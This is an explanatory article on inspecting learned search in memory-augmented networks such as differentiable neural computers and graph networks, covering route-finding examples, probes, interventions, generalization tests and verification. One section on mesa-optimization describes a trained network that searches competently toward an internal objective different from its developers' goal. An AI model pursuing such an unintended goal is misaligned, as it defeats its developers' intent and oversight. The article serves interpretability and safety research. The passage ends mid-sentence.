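# Inspecting and verifying learned search in neural networks with explicit memory

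## What learned search over explicit memory is and what checking it involves

Learned search is search that a neural network performs using a procedure it learned in training, not one a programmer wrote. While processing a single input, the network generates candidate solutions or paths, evaluates them and chooses among them. Some networks do this with the help of explicit memory, which is storage separate from the network's weights, with distinct locations that the network reads and writes as it runs. The storage can be a matrix with numbered rows, or a graph whose nodes each carry a vector of numbers. A common test problem is route finding, in which the network receives a list of connections and two places and has to return the shortest path from one to the other.

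Explicit memory appeals to people who have to judge whether a network is trustworthy, because it might store the intermediate results of a search at known locations. In a route-finding network, an inspector could then read the shortest distance found so far to a junction, change it to see what happens, and compare it with the value a textbook algorithm would hold at that step. Ordinary networks have no obvious place to look for such results. How much explicit memory helps in practice is an empirical question, and answering it requires care about what "search" and "memory" mean.

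### Search, planning and stored heuristics

Much of the vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Planning algorithms qualify because they search over sequences of future actions before acting. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, describe the familiar search algorithms in similar terms, as generating candidates, evaluating them and using the results to narrow the space. Researchers still disagree about what should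 count as search inside a network.

The alternative to learned search is a stored heuristic, a rule fixed in the weights during training that gives an answer without comparing alternatives at run time. Hubinger and colleagues thought stored heuristics generally suited the networks of their day, because developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it.

A small graph shows why behaviour alone often fails to separate the two. It has four nodes, S, A, B and C, and five two-way edges with lengths S–A 4, S–B 1, B–A 2, A–C 1 and B–C 5. The task is to find the shortest route from S to C. Four routes visit no node twice: S–A–C has length 5, S–B–C has 6, S–A–B–C has 11 and S–B–A–C has 4. A search compares these routes, whole or in pieces, and returns S–B–A–C. A crude rule that always takes the shortest edge to an unvisited node returns the same route without comparing any. Telling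 them apart by their outputs requires a different graph. If B–C has length 2.5 instead of 5, the shortest route is S–B–C at 3.5, but the rule still goes through A, for a total of 4. The rule is a shortcut, a procedure that gives the right outputs on the data at hand without being the intended one.

Why would training ever produce search when rules are so cheap? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose an environment contains *N* situations, each needing its own policy, and training can apply a total "optimization power" of *P*. Giving the network the ability to apply an amount *x* of optimization at run time uses up *f(x)* of the total. Training spreads the remainder over all the situations, whereas a network that searches can spend all of *x* on the one in front of it. The optimization that reaches each situation is therefore

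$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

As *N* grows, the fraction shrinks but *x* does not, so run-time search becomes the better option. An environment of randomly generated graphs has an enormous *N*. The model rests on many questionable simplifications, as its authors say, and they also list pressures against run-time search. A penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance, and gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps, may never reach a search procedure that helps only when most of its parts are in place.

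They also thought that recurrent networks and neural Turing machines (the direct ancestor of one of the designs below) were more likely to end up searching, because these architectures can carry out a wide range of computations. The ability to save and recall intermediate results also makes search more likely. The networks whose memory may make search visible are therefore among those where they most expected it to appear.

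### Why the objective of a search matters

When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the training process is called the base optimizer, and the criterion it applies is the base objective. The trained network is called the mesa-optimizer, and it searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective, the mesa-objective. A recent textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), still defines a mesa-optimizer as a model that searches for a good answer, for instance by planning, instead of memorizing one for each situation. It adds that this can happen in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word.

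The two objectives have to agree only on the training data. In the standard example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door.

A network could make the same mistake on the four-node graph. If the edges in its training graphs all cost nearly the same, the route with the fewest edges is nearly always the lowest-cost route, so a network that minimizes the number of edges scores about as well as one that minimizes cost. In the graph above, S–A–C is one of the routes with the fewest edges, but it costs 5, while the three-edge route S–B–A–C costs 4. A network that returned S–A–C would be searching properly but minimizing the number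 of edges instead of the cost.

Safety researchers worry about this kind of failure because an agent that keeps planning well toward a goal its developers never chose is usually more dangerous than one that breaks down on unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between base objective and mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. They list as a separate concern that a network may be running a powerful search that nobody intended. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a network for a box-pushing puzzle, concludes that understanding how networks plan and represent their objective could be key to detecting, preventing or correcting mismatches between objectives.

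A network that finds routes through small graphs poses no risk itself, but it is useful for testing inspection methods. A textbook algorithm for shortest paths gives the correct answer and every correct intermediate value, so a researcher can check a method's findings against them. Few other learned behaviours allow this check.

### A matrix as memory: the differentiable neural computer

The best-known network with a memory matrix it can read and write is the differentiable neural computer (DNC), which Graves, Wayne and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). They objected that ordinary networks use their weights and neuron activity for both computation and storage. Such a network cannot allocate new storage when a task needs more, and it struggles to apply one procedure to different values of a variable.

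A DNC has a controller, which determines what to read and write, and a memory matrix *M* with *N* rows (the locations) and *W* columns. Wayne and Graves (2016) compare the controller to a computer's processor and the matrix to its random-access memory in a companion article, *Differentiable neural computers*. The controller in the published experiments is an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, which carries its own hidden state, a vector of activations, from one step to the next.

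A differentiable neural computer (DNC) spreads each read over all rows of its memory, in proportions called a read weighting, whereas a conventional computer fetches the contents of exactly one address. The DNC reads this way so that it can be trained by gradient descent, which relies on calculating how a slight change in the controller's output would change the result. An all-or-nothing choice of row would not provide that information.

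There are two ways of finding a row to read. One is content lookup. The controller emits a key, a vector *k* as long as a row, and a strength *β* of at least 1. The memory system computes the cosine similarity between the key and each row, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and passes the results through a softmax:

$$c_i = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \cos(k, M_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta \cos(k, M_j)\big)} .$$

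Here $M_i$ is row *i* and $c_i$ is the share of attention it gets. A higher strength *β* concentrates attention on the rows that best match the key. If one row in a memory of ten matches the key exactly and the other nine are unrelated to it, the matching row gets only 23 percent of the attention with *β* = 1, but 99.96 percent with *β* = 10. The key may also be incomplete. A key that encodes "from S, to somewhere" can retrieve a row that also holds the destination, which is how a DNC can follow a connection.

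What the controller gets back is the weighted sum of the rows,

$$r = \sum_i w_i M_i ,$$

where *w* is the read weighting. If the weighting is sharp, *r* is close to the content of one row. If it is flat, *r* is a blend that may correspond to nothing anyone stored.

Writing works by partial erasure followed by addition. The controller emits an erase vector *e*, with entries between 0 and 1, and a write vector *v*. With a write weighting *u*, every entry of the matrix changes according to

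$$M_{ij} \leftarrow M_{ij}\,(1 - u_i e_j) + u_i v_j .$$

If $u_i = 1$ and the erase vector is all ones, *v* replaces the old content of row $i$. Rows with $u_i = 0$ don't change. The system can write to rows found by content lookup or to unused rows. To find unused rows, it keeps a usage number between 0 and 1 for each row, which rises with every write and which the controller can lower after a read.

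The other way of finding a row to read relies on the order of writing. An *N* × *N* matrix *L* of temporal links records which location followed which, and each write updates it by

$$L_{ij} \leftarrow (1 - u_i - u_j)\,L_{ij} + u_i p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ says to what degree row *j* was the last one written before this step. If a DNC writes row 1 and then row 2, the entry $L_{21}$ comes out near 1. Multiplying *L* by a weighting focused on row 1 then shifts the focus to row 2, and multiplying by the transpose of *L* shifts it back. The final read weighting is a mixture of the backward shift, the content lookup and the forward shift, in proportions that the controller sets at every step.

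A shortest-path run has four phases, which Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) call description, query, planning and answer in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*. The network first receives the edges one at a time, then the start and end nodes. It then has some steps with no input, in which it can only read and change its memory. Graves and colleagues allowed ten of these steps. Finally, the network outputs the edges of a path. Graves and colleagues' DNC was much better at following a given route through the London Underground (98.8 percent) than at finding a shortest one (55.3 percent).

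The write weightings from the description phase show which memory row holds which edge. Shamshoum and colleagues point out that one can then plot the read weightings from the planning phase on the graph to see which parts of it the network reads as it locates its target.

Differentiable neural computers also leave misleading traces. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) found three faults in the original design that affect both inspection and performance. The cosine similarity compares the lookup key with the whole memory row, including the part the network is trying to retrieve, which makes lookups noisy and flat. Freeing a row lowers its usage number but doesn't erase its content, so lookups still find stale entries. And when write weightings are not sharp, noise builds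 up in the link matrix, and following several links in a row blurs the result exponentially. Csordás and Schmidhuber also note that the write vectors and lookup keys are hard for a human to interpret, so an inspector may be able to find where something is stored without being able to read it.

### A graph as memory: message passing and hints

In the second kind of explicit memory, the layout of the memory matches the structure of the problem. A graph network stores a state vector at each node of a graph and updates it using messages from the node's neighbours. In the framework from *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), an update computes a result for each edge, pools the results at each node, and then computes the node's new state. The network reuses the same functions across all edges and all nodes, so a network trained on graphs with 20 nodes will also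 run on graphs with 2,000, though its output is not guaranteed to be correct.

To imitate an algorithm, researchers usually wrap this update in a scheme called encode-process-decode. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, write it roughly as follows, for node *i* at step *t*:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{enc}\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{upd}\Big(z_i^{(t)},\ \max_j\, \mathrm{msg}\big(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}, e_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

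$$y_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{dec}\big(z_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t)}\big)$$

The encoder combines the current input *x* with the node's previous state *h*. The processor (middle line) computes a message along each edge from a neighbour *j*, keeps the largest value in each position across these messages, and updates the state. The decoder turns the state into a readable output *y*, parts of which can become the input of the next step. Another small network estimates when to stop.

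The scheme resembles the algorithms it is meant to learn. Take Bellman–Ford, a classical method for cheapest paths. Every node stores the lowest cost at which anyone has so far reached it from the start, and in each round it applies

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(x_i^{(t)},\ \min_j \big(x_j^{(t)} + e_{ji}\big)\Big),$$

where $e_{ji}$ is the cost of the edge from *j* to *i*. The neighbour's value plus the edge cost is a message, and the minimum is a way of pooling messages (a maximum does the same job once the signs are reversed). Breadth-first search is simpler. Each node stores one bit, which becomes 1 as soon as any neighbour's bit is 1, so that the search spreads outward one edge per round and ignores costs.

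Training on final answers alone does not force a network to work this way, so researchers often train it to predict hints, which are recorded intermediate states of a known algorithm. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) supply hints for 30 textbook algorithms. They argue that input–output pairs may not identify an algorithm. Insertion sort and bubble sort, for example, return the same list, and only their hints differ. The benchmark is still widely used, including in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026).

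The network predicts the hint for each step. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) explains that this prediction is either used only for scoring or fed back into the processor as input for the next step. The benchmark's own baselines feed it back. During training, they replace the predicted hint with the true one half of the time, which keeps early errors from disrupting every later step. The benchmark also uses the number of hints to set how many steps the network takes when tested, so a network evaluated this way does not have to work out when to stop.

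Unlike a DNC, a network trained on hints comes with a decoder that turns its memory into familiar quantities. But each node's state vector (32 numbers in the 2019 experiments) passes from step to step alongside the decoded values, and it can carry information that no hint describes. According to the benchmark paper, networks trained on hints usually deviate from the target algorithm in subtle ways. A larger limitation is that someone who trains on hints has already chosen the procedure and can check only whether the network follows it. A DNC trained on shortest paths receives no record of intermediate steps, so an inspector has to discover whatever procedure it uses.

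### The four-node graph in both memories

The two algorithms give these values when run from S on the graph above, with all nodes updating at once. Brackets show the predecessor, the neighbour just before the node on the best route.

| After round | S | A | B | C | Reached by breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | S |
| 1 | 0 | 4 (S) | 1 (S) | ∞ | S, A, B |
| 2 | 0 | 3 (B) | 1 (S) | 5 (A) | S, A, B, C |
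| 3 | 0 | 3 (B) | 1 (S) | 4 (A) | no change |

Breadth-first search finishes when it reaches C at step 2, but Bellman–Ford needs another round. In round 2, Bellman–Ford finds the lower-weight route to A through B, but it computes C's distance from A's old distance of 4 and gets 5. It lowers C's distance in round 3.

The predecessors are already final after round 2. Tracing them back from C gives the shortest route, S–B–A–C, but the distance stored at C is still that of S–A–C. A network that stopped one round early would therefore pass any test that checked only the route.

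In a graph network that executes Bellman–Ford faithfully, the decoder should produce these numbers at each node after each round. Veličković and colleagues represent infinity by the length of the longest shortest path plus one, which is 5 on this graph when starting from S. An inspector could therefore easily misread a 5 at node C, which could mean either "not reached yet" or "reached at distance 5". The breadth-first bit, which their network learns at the same time, shows which is meant.

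A DNC would instead receive ten entries such as "S, A, 4", with every edge listed in both directions. If it used its memory tidily, it would fill ten rows with these entries and another with the query. A search outward from S would show up as read weightings on the rows that start at S, then on those that start at A or B. (In the published DNC tasks, the edge labels were names and the shortest path was the one with the fewest edges, so breadth-first search is the closer comparison.) The design does not determine where the running totals would go. They could occupy new rows, overwrite old ones, or stay in the controller's hidden state. In a graph network, the inspector knows beforehand that anything about C should be at C, but in a DNC the inspector must first find where it is stored.

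The example also shows that intermediate values can distinguish algorithms whose final results match. Dijkstra's algorithm, another classical method, repeatedly finalizes the remaining node with the lowest cost. On this graph it finalizes S, then B, which gives C a cost of 1 + 5 = 6. It then finalizes A, which lowers C's cost to 4. The final costs and predecessors are the same as Bellman–Ford's. The only visible difference at C is its first finite cost, which is 6 under Dijkstra and 5 under Bellman–Ford.

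### What a transformer offers in place of a memory

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have no separate store of this sort. A transformer turns each piece of its input into a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions, and every component adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Intermediate results are held in the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, where they are mixed with the layers' other outputs.

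NicholasKees and janus point out that information flows only upward through the layers, so the number of layers caps the number of sequential steps in a single prediction. Layers also do not share weights, so a subroutine needed at five depths has to be learned five times. The Bellman–Ford run above would need at least three layers that had each learned the update, and a graph whose shortest routes had more edges would need more. A graph network learns the update once and repeats it. A language model can take more steps by writing text and rereading it, but it then has to put its intermediate results into words.

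The distinction between explicit memory and activations is less sharp than the terms suggest. A graph network's node states are also activations, and in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) build a graph network from a transformer-style attention layer. Its states count as explicit memory here because each belongs to a known node and the same update reads and rewrites it at every step.

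### Four claims about a trained network

Someone who has examined a network of this kind may want to make any of four claims about it. Each would let a user rely on the network more than the one before, but the claims do not form a strict hierarchy, since a network with a perfectly readable memory can still fail on every large graph.

The most modest claim is that the answers stay right on graphs larger than or different from those in training. The CLRS benchmark, for example, trains on graphs of 16 nodes and tests on graphs of 64. Even this claim needs to specify whether "right" applies to single nodes or whole graphs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested the Pointer Graph Network as a baseline on graphs of 1,600 nodes, and it gave the correct breadth-first output for 98.5 percent of the nodes but did not get any whole graph correct. A correct answer can also come from the wrong procedure,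 as the cheapest-edge rule shows.

A more ambitious claim is that one can decode the memory. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as the current cost of reaching C, from the network's memory or activations. The probe should be simple because a DNC's matrix contains the whole list of edges, so a powerful enough probe could solve the shortest-path problem itself and output a distance that the network never computed. Even a probe too simple to do this shows only a correlation. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that seemed to find "king safety" in a chess program but might equally have detected the number of pieces on the board.

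The next claim is that the decoded contents drive the network's behaviour and follow an identifiable procedure. Testing this requires changing an entry mid-run and checking whether the result changes as predicted. If the procedure is Bellman–Ford, raising A's cost from 3 to 10 after round 2 should keep C at 5 in round 3. A should recover to 3 from its neighbours in that same round, and C should reach 4 one round late. Lowering A's cost to 0 instead should cause a permanent error, with C settling at 1, because the algorithm only accepts lower values. A network that passed both tests would be hard to explain as anything but a close variant of Bellman–Ford.

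Editing decodable information does not always change what a network does. In a Sokoban-playing network (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), edits based on a probe for the boxes' future movements redirected the agent's next move in 82.5 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for a probe of the agent's own movements. Part of that gap may come from the many moves in which the agent is pushing a box, when, according to the paper, the signals for its own movement have no influence. Someone asking about a network's objective needs a claim that includes which quantity the search minimizes.

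The strongest claim about a network is that it is correct on every input of a stated class, including untested ones. Verification establishes this by proof or exhaustive check. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova make verification feasible by restricting node and edge states to a small finite set and letting each node receive exactly one message per step. A person can then check every possible transition against the intended algorithm, and the guarantee covers graphs of any size. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses learning theory to prove when a trained network will execute an algorithm exactly. Its result for flooding a message through a network covers arbitrarily large graphs. For breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, the nodes need identifying numbers, and the number of bits available to store them limits the size of the graphs the guarantee covers.

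## Testing networks with addressable memory on larger problems

Suppose a differentiable neural computer reliably finds shortest paths in graphs of up to 75 edges but fails on graphs of 300. It may have learned a shortcut that only works on small graphs, or it may have learned a sound procedure but run out of memory rows for the edges or steps before it had to answer. A single score on larger graphs can't distinguish these explanations, so a tester has to vary the graph size, the number of rows and the number of steps separately. These tests also have to be repeated over several training runs, because networks with the same design and data but different random seeds can learn different procedures.

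### The 2016 scores

Graves, Wayne and their co-authors trained their DNC on randomly generated graphs, in lessons of increasing difficulty. In the traversal task, the network receives a starting node and a list of edge labels and must return the route they describe. They report that the DNC averaged 98.8 percent on the final lesson after about a million training examples. The best LSTM from an extensive search over settings averaged 37 percent after almost two million examples and never completed the first lesson. An LSTM has to hold the whole graph in its activations, so the comparison is good evidence that external memory helps a network store and look up a graph.

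Graves and colleagues then tested the DNC, without retraining, on a map of the London Underground with 84 connections. It scored 98.8 percent on following random seven-step routes and 55.3 percent on finding four-step shortest paths. Only the second task requires search, and the network failed it almost half the time even though they restricted its output to connections that left the current station. They also fixed the number of planning steps at ten, so it is unclear whether the network had learned a poor procedure or had too little time to run a good one.

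### Adding rows to the memory

Graves and colleagues expected that a DNC could train with a small memory and later use a larger one without retraining, because the mechanism that finds unused rows works the same way at any memory size. However, memory size does affect content lookup. Shamshoum and colleagues trained DNCs on graphs of up to 75 edges with a memory of 200 rows. With the same memory, accuracy dropped on graphs of around 200 edges, as expected when the rows run out. When they enlarged the memory to 1,000 rows, accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs of every size, including those the network had handled well before.

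Their explanation is that the softmax spreads attention over every row, including rows that hold nothing useful. In the simplest case, one row matches the lookup key perfectly (similarity 1) and the others are unrelated to it (similarity 0). With *N* rows and strength *β*, the matching row gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N - 1} .$$

At a strength of 5, the matching row's weight is 0.43 with 200 rows and 0.13 with 1,000. Even if the 800 new rows are blank, the matching row contributes less than a third as much to the controller's input as it did in training. In a real DNC the other rows are rarely blank, because soft writes leave a little noise everywhere.

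Dividing the strength by a temperature *τ* below 1 counters the dilution by sharpening the softmax. Shamshoum and colleagues found by trial that *τ* = 0.85 worked for doubling the memory and *τ* = 0.65 for enlarging it fivefold. In the example, a temperature of 0.65 raises the weight in the 1,000-row memory from 0.13 to 0.69, above the original 0.43. Restoring 0.43 would take a temperature of about 0.76. For a lookup with strength 3, a temperature of 0.65 restores the original weight almost exactly. Since the controller chooses a new strength for each lookup, no single temperature can undo the dilution for every lookup.

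With the temperature at 0.65, the network worked on much larger graphs but lost some accuracy on small ones, which fill only a small part of the enlarged memory. Shamshoum and colleagues therefore let the memory grow with the input. They started with 200 rows and a temperature of 1. Whenever the network used more than 65 percent of the rows, they doubled the memory and multiplied the temperature by 0.85. This kept accuracy high on small graphs as well. These changes did not alter the trained weights, so the near-zero score at 1,000 rows came from a fault in the lookup and was not evidence of a bad procedure.

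### Adding planning steps

In ten input-free planning steps, a network with two read heads can make twenty sharp reads, too few to cover the 75 edges of the largest training graphs. A DNC could save time by packing facts about several neighbours into one memory row, but Shamshoum and colleagues argue that this saves only a limited factor, so the number of steps has to grow with the input.

They compared constant budgets with an adaptive one of *n* planning steps for a graph of *n* edges. The network with ten steps generalized poorly to larger graphs. The adaptive network did much better with about the same training computation. Only the largest constant budget came close, and it took four times as much computation to train. The pattern was similar for convex hulls, where the task is to find the smallest convex polygon around a set of points. Extra steps didn't help in associative recall,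 where the network sees a list and must return the item that follows a given one. A good lookup solves that task almost immediately, so this result makes it less likely that extra computation helps with every task.

One can also change the number of steps after training. Shamshoum and colleagues write $A_n(p)$ for a network's accuracy on inputs of size *n* when it gets *p* planning steps, and they measured it for every *p* from 0 to 300. On shortest paths, the network trained with ten steps worked only when it got between about 5 and 15. With more time it did worse, so it had evidently learned to produce its answer at a particular moment. The adaptive network's accuracy was low for small *p*, rose abruptly and then stayed high however many steps followed. They locate the start of this plateau at

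$$p^*(n) = \min\{\,p : A_n(p) > 0.9 \max_q A_n(q)\,\} .$$

They interpret the plateau as a sign that the network has finished computing and is holding its answer until queried. On shortest paths, $p^*(n)$ was close to *n*, the budget used in training, even for graphs much larger than the training graphs.

We can't infer the time the problem itself requires from $p^*(n)$. In another experiment, Shamshoum and colleagues allowed $n^2$ steps, or 5,625 for a graph of 75 edges. Training became so slow that they stopped it after 3 percent of the last lesson, yet the network already outscored those with smaller budgets on large graphs. It reached its plateau after a nearly constant number of steps. They suggest that the long wait trained the network to hold an answer and then to find a more compact representation of the graph. Another possible explanation is that the shortest paths stayed short as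 the number of edges grew. The training graphs in the last lesson had paths of only two to five edges, and a graph can gain many edges without its paths getting longer. A test of a search procedure should therefore increase the path length as well as the edge count.

A plateau also doesn't guarantee a correct procedure. In the minimum cut problem, the goal is to find the smallest set of edges whose removal disconnects a graph. The best algorithm Shamshoum and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the number of nodes times the number of edges. Training with that many steps was slow and unstable, and no step budget they tried gave good results on larger graphs, yet a network with a large constant budget still reached a plateau. On convex hulls, they saw better generalization without a plateau. A network that settles quickly on a wrong answer will also have a flat curve, so the height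 of the plateau on large inputs matters more than whether there is one.

### Seeds that fail, and a repair

Some networks trained with the adaptive budget still failed. When Shamshoum and colleagues changed just the random seed, some networks worked only near the number of steps used in training, as the networks trained with ten steps had. Performance reached a plateau only with the successful seeds.

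They suspected that the failed networks had overfitted to the exact length of the planning phase, and continued training them with a random number of extra steps. When the length of the phase is unpredictable, a network does best to finish and keep the result in memory. They drew the extra steps from a geometric distribution with at least a 95 percent chance of ending within another *p*(*n*) steps. For a budget of 50, the average is about 17 extra steps. As a control, they gave copies of the networks a fixed number of extra steps equal to this average. The random steps produced a plateau and much better accuracy on larger inputs, both in associative recall and for a failed shortest-path seed. The fixed steps made little difference. Because both groups had the same average planning time, the improvement must come from the unpredictability.

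This is strong evidence about the cause of the failure, but it comes from a few repaired networks and gives no failure rate. A tester who trained only one network could have concluded either that DNCs learn a general shortest-path procedure or that they don't, depending on the network.

### Repairs to the controller and the links

A controller can also fail even with enough memory and time. In *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, Ofner and Kern (2021) suspected that on long inputs the controller's internal state drifts into regions not visited in training. They tried two remedies. One squeezes the state into a fixed range at every step, and the other adds a training penalty that pulls nearby states closer together. Both encourage the controller to return to earlier states, as a program loops through the same few instructions. They trained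 on sequences of 5 to 15 items with 50 memory rows and ten seeds per task and design, then enlarged the memory to 500 rows. The table gives the longest input on which the median network stayed above 95 percent.

| Task | Standard, 50 rows | Both remedies, 50 rows | Standard, 500 rows | Both remedies, 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 23 | 48 | 10 | 15 |
| Copy | 17 | 39 | 10 | 150 |
| Differences between neighbours | 24 | 37 | 20 | 250 |
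| Add two sequences | 40 | 41 | 60 | 400 |
| Evaluate a logical formula | 32 | 29 | 25 | 20 |
| Shift by half the length | 16 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Find a given numeral | 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The standard controller usually got worse with more memory, consistent with the dilution that Shamshoum and colleagues later described. Ofner and Kern also tested a controller with no state of its own, and with the enlarged memory it missed the 95 percent mark at every length on every task. State drift can't explain that failure, so the problem was probably how the network used its memory. The two remedies helped greatly with copying, differences and addition. Sorting with 500 rows went better than the table suggests, since the median network stayed at about 90 percent almost up to the new limit. The remedies brought no real improvement on the last three tasks.

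Ofner and Kern plotted the controller's states and found that they often moved in loops in networks that handled long inputs. In many networks that failed, the states drifted steadily into regions they hadn't visited before. Some networks whose states looped still failed to find numerals in longer lists, so loops are a useful hint that a network has learned a general procedure, but they don't establish it.

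The blurring of a DNC's temporal links needs a separate repair. If each step along the links keeps 90 percent of the attention on the right row and loses the rest for good, only 35 percent remains after ten steps. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller sharpen the distribution after each step by raising every weight to a power *s* and rescaling:

$$S(d, s)_i = \frac{d_i^{\,s}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,s}} .$$

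With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and *s* = 3, the larger weight becomes 0.999, so the errors no longer build up. They tested this on a task in which the network must store and repeat up to 14 sequences with only 16 rows, which it has to reuse. The original DNC failed, but a version that sharpened its links and erased freed rows reached zero error. However, sharpening made associative recall worse, and their best network for answering questions about short stories did not use it. They recommend treating it as an option to try for each task.

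### Newer designs with external memory

Since 2025, researchers have also attached external memories to language models, but not all of their experiments test larger problems. In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) trained small transformers to save solved subproblems with special read and write commands. On the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit), the memory made solutions considerably shorter when there were seven or more items. The researchers trained and tested with 4 to 10 items, so the accuracy scores are only weak evidence of whether the procedure would work with 20.

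In *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, Das, Ko and colleagues (2025) trained a model on short passages and tested it on longer ones padded with irrelevant text. The model reads its memory repeatedly, updating the query each time, and stops when two successive results are nearly the same or it reaches a maximum number of reads, so the number of reads doesn't have to be tuned to each input. It generalized better than the memory-based and recurrent models they compared it with, but for questions that require connecting two facts, it needed to be told the relevant facts in 1 percent of the training examples. They warn that the read and write operations can become numerically unstable on very long inputs, and they offer an optional filter that removes irrelevant text first. Scores obtained with the filter depend on its quality as well as the memory's.

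*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) separates problem, memory and steps most thoroughly. Its network stores each record under the current position of a set of counters, which wrap around after *L* positions. The controller can move a counter forward or back, reset it, or retrieve the latest record stored at a matching position, but it never receives the position itself as input. If it did, position 300 would be new to a controller trained on inputs of 40 symbols, whereas "same position as before" means the same thing at any length. To reverse a string, the controller moves a counter forward as it reads the symbols and backward as it outputs them.

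He and Wu trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500, using 15 tasks with three seeds each. Of the 45 networks, 30 learned the training lengths, and 27 of those stayed at least 99 percent accurate on average on the longer strings. The other 15, all on five of the harder tasks, never learned even the training lengths. Among ordinary transformers, 19 learned the training lengths, but none of them generalized to longer strings.

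They could replace the counters after training without changing the controller. With counters that together distinguished just over a million positions, every string-reversing network reversed a million symbols without error, including networks that had trained on no more than five. With smaller counters, the errors followed a formula. Once a string of *n* random bits is longer than *L*, some lookups return a bit from the wrong place, which is correct half the time, so accuracy should be

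$$\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n - L)}{n} .$$

For *L* = 60 and *n* = 120, the formula gives 75 percent. The measured accuracies differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average. Failure at the point where the memory runs out, and by the predicted amount, is better evidence that a network has learned a procedure than high accuracy on longer strings alone.

He and Wu's networks use soft lookups in training but select exactly one record in testing. When He and Wu used soft lookups in testing too, every network still handled inputs of the training lengths, but accuracy at 500 symbols fell to between 48 and 71 percent on the tasks that require memory. This supports the diagnosis that blurred addressing, rather than the controller, often limits a DNC on large inputs.

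A multiplication procedure written by hand was exact for inputs up to length 100 when it had extra steps with no input, but scored at most 52 percent without those steps. This shows that the memory can support multiplication given enough steps, but no trained network learned to do it.

One test uses short inputs to check whether a network relies on a quantity that will take unfamiliar values on long ones. Some controllers received a step counter as an additional input, and the test shifted the counter's value on short strings to what it would be on long ones. Networks trained on modular arithmetic changed 33 to 55 percent of their answers, and the same networks failed at length 500. Networks trained on reversal hardly changed their answers and remained exact.

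### Which larger inputs to choose

Random test inputs can miss rare but important cases. In the sum of two random binary numbers, a carry passes through a position only if the two digits there differ, which happens half the time, so a carry very rarely travels 20 places. The Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned arithmetic, did well on random numbers a hundred times longer than its training examples, but it failed in later tests with long carries.

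Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, therefore test both random numbers and numbers made of one repeated digit. Their networks are small controllers that move over an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They are trained on every action of a handwritten program but not its internal states, which is much more guidance than a DNC gets from final answers. Several controllers trained to add numbers of at most three digits were correct on every test up to 5,000 digits, and several trained to multiply numbers of at most five digits were correct on every test up to 1,000 digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines took about 50 million correct actions. Results varied with the training schedule, and further training did not always help.

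Papazov and colleagues also built controllers by hand that match the correct program on every possible input of the training lengths but stop too early on longer inputs. For binary addition, such a controller needs 14 internal states, only three more than the correct program. Many of their trained networks were large enough to learn this faulty version, yet most of them passed the tests on long inputs. Why training tends to produce the general procedure is still an open question.

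He and Wu prove that for a controller of limited size, there is a length such that a network correct on all inputs up to that length is correct on every input its memory can hold. However, a tester may have no way to find that length. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two of their grid controllers and calculate a length such that, if the two agree on all inputs up to it, they agree on all inputs. A network that passes tests at 5,000 digits could therefore still fail at 5,001, and being certain that it won't requires examining the controller.

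## Testing graph networks on larger and differently shaped graphs

Graph networks avoid two of the problems that DNCs have with larger inputs. Their memory grows with the graph, because each node has its own state, and the standard benchmarks run them for as many steps as the reference algorithm takes. If a graph network fails on a large graph, the cause is therefore probably the update it learned. A faulty update can be hard to notice, because a network may reproduce every hint in its training data and still go wrong a dozen steps later.

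### Algorithmic alignment

Bellman–Ford is an example of dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a problem from the answers to smaller ones. In general form, the answer for item *i* in round *k* is

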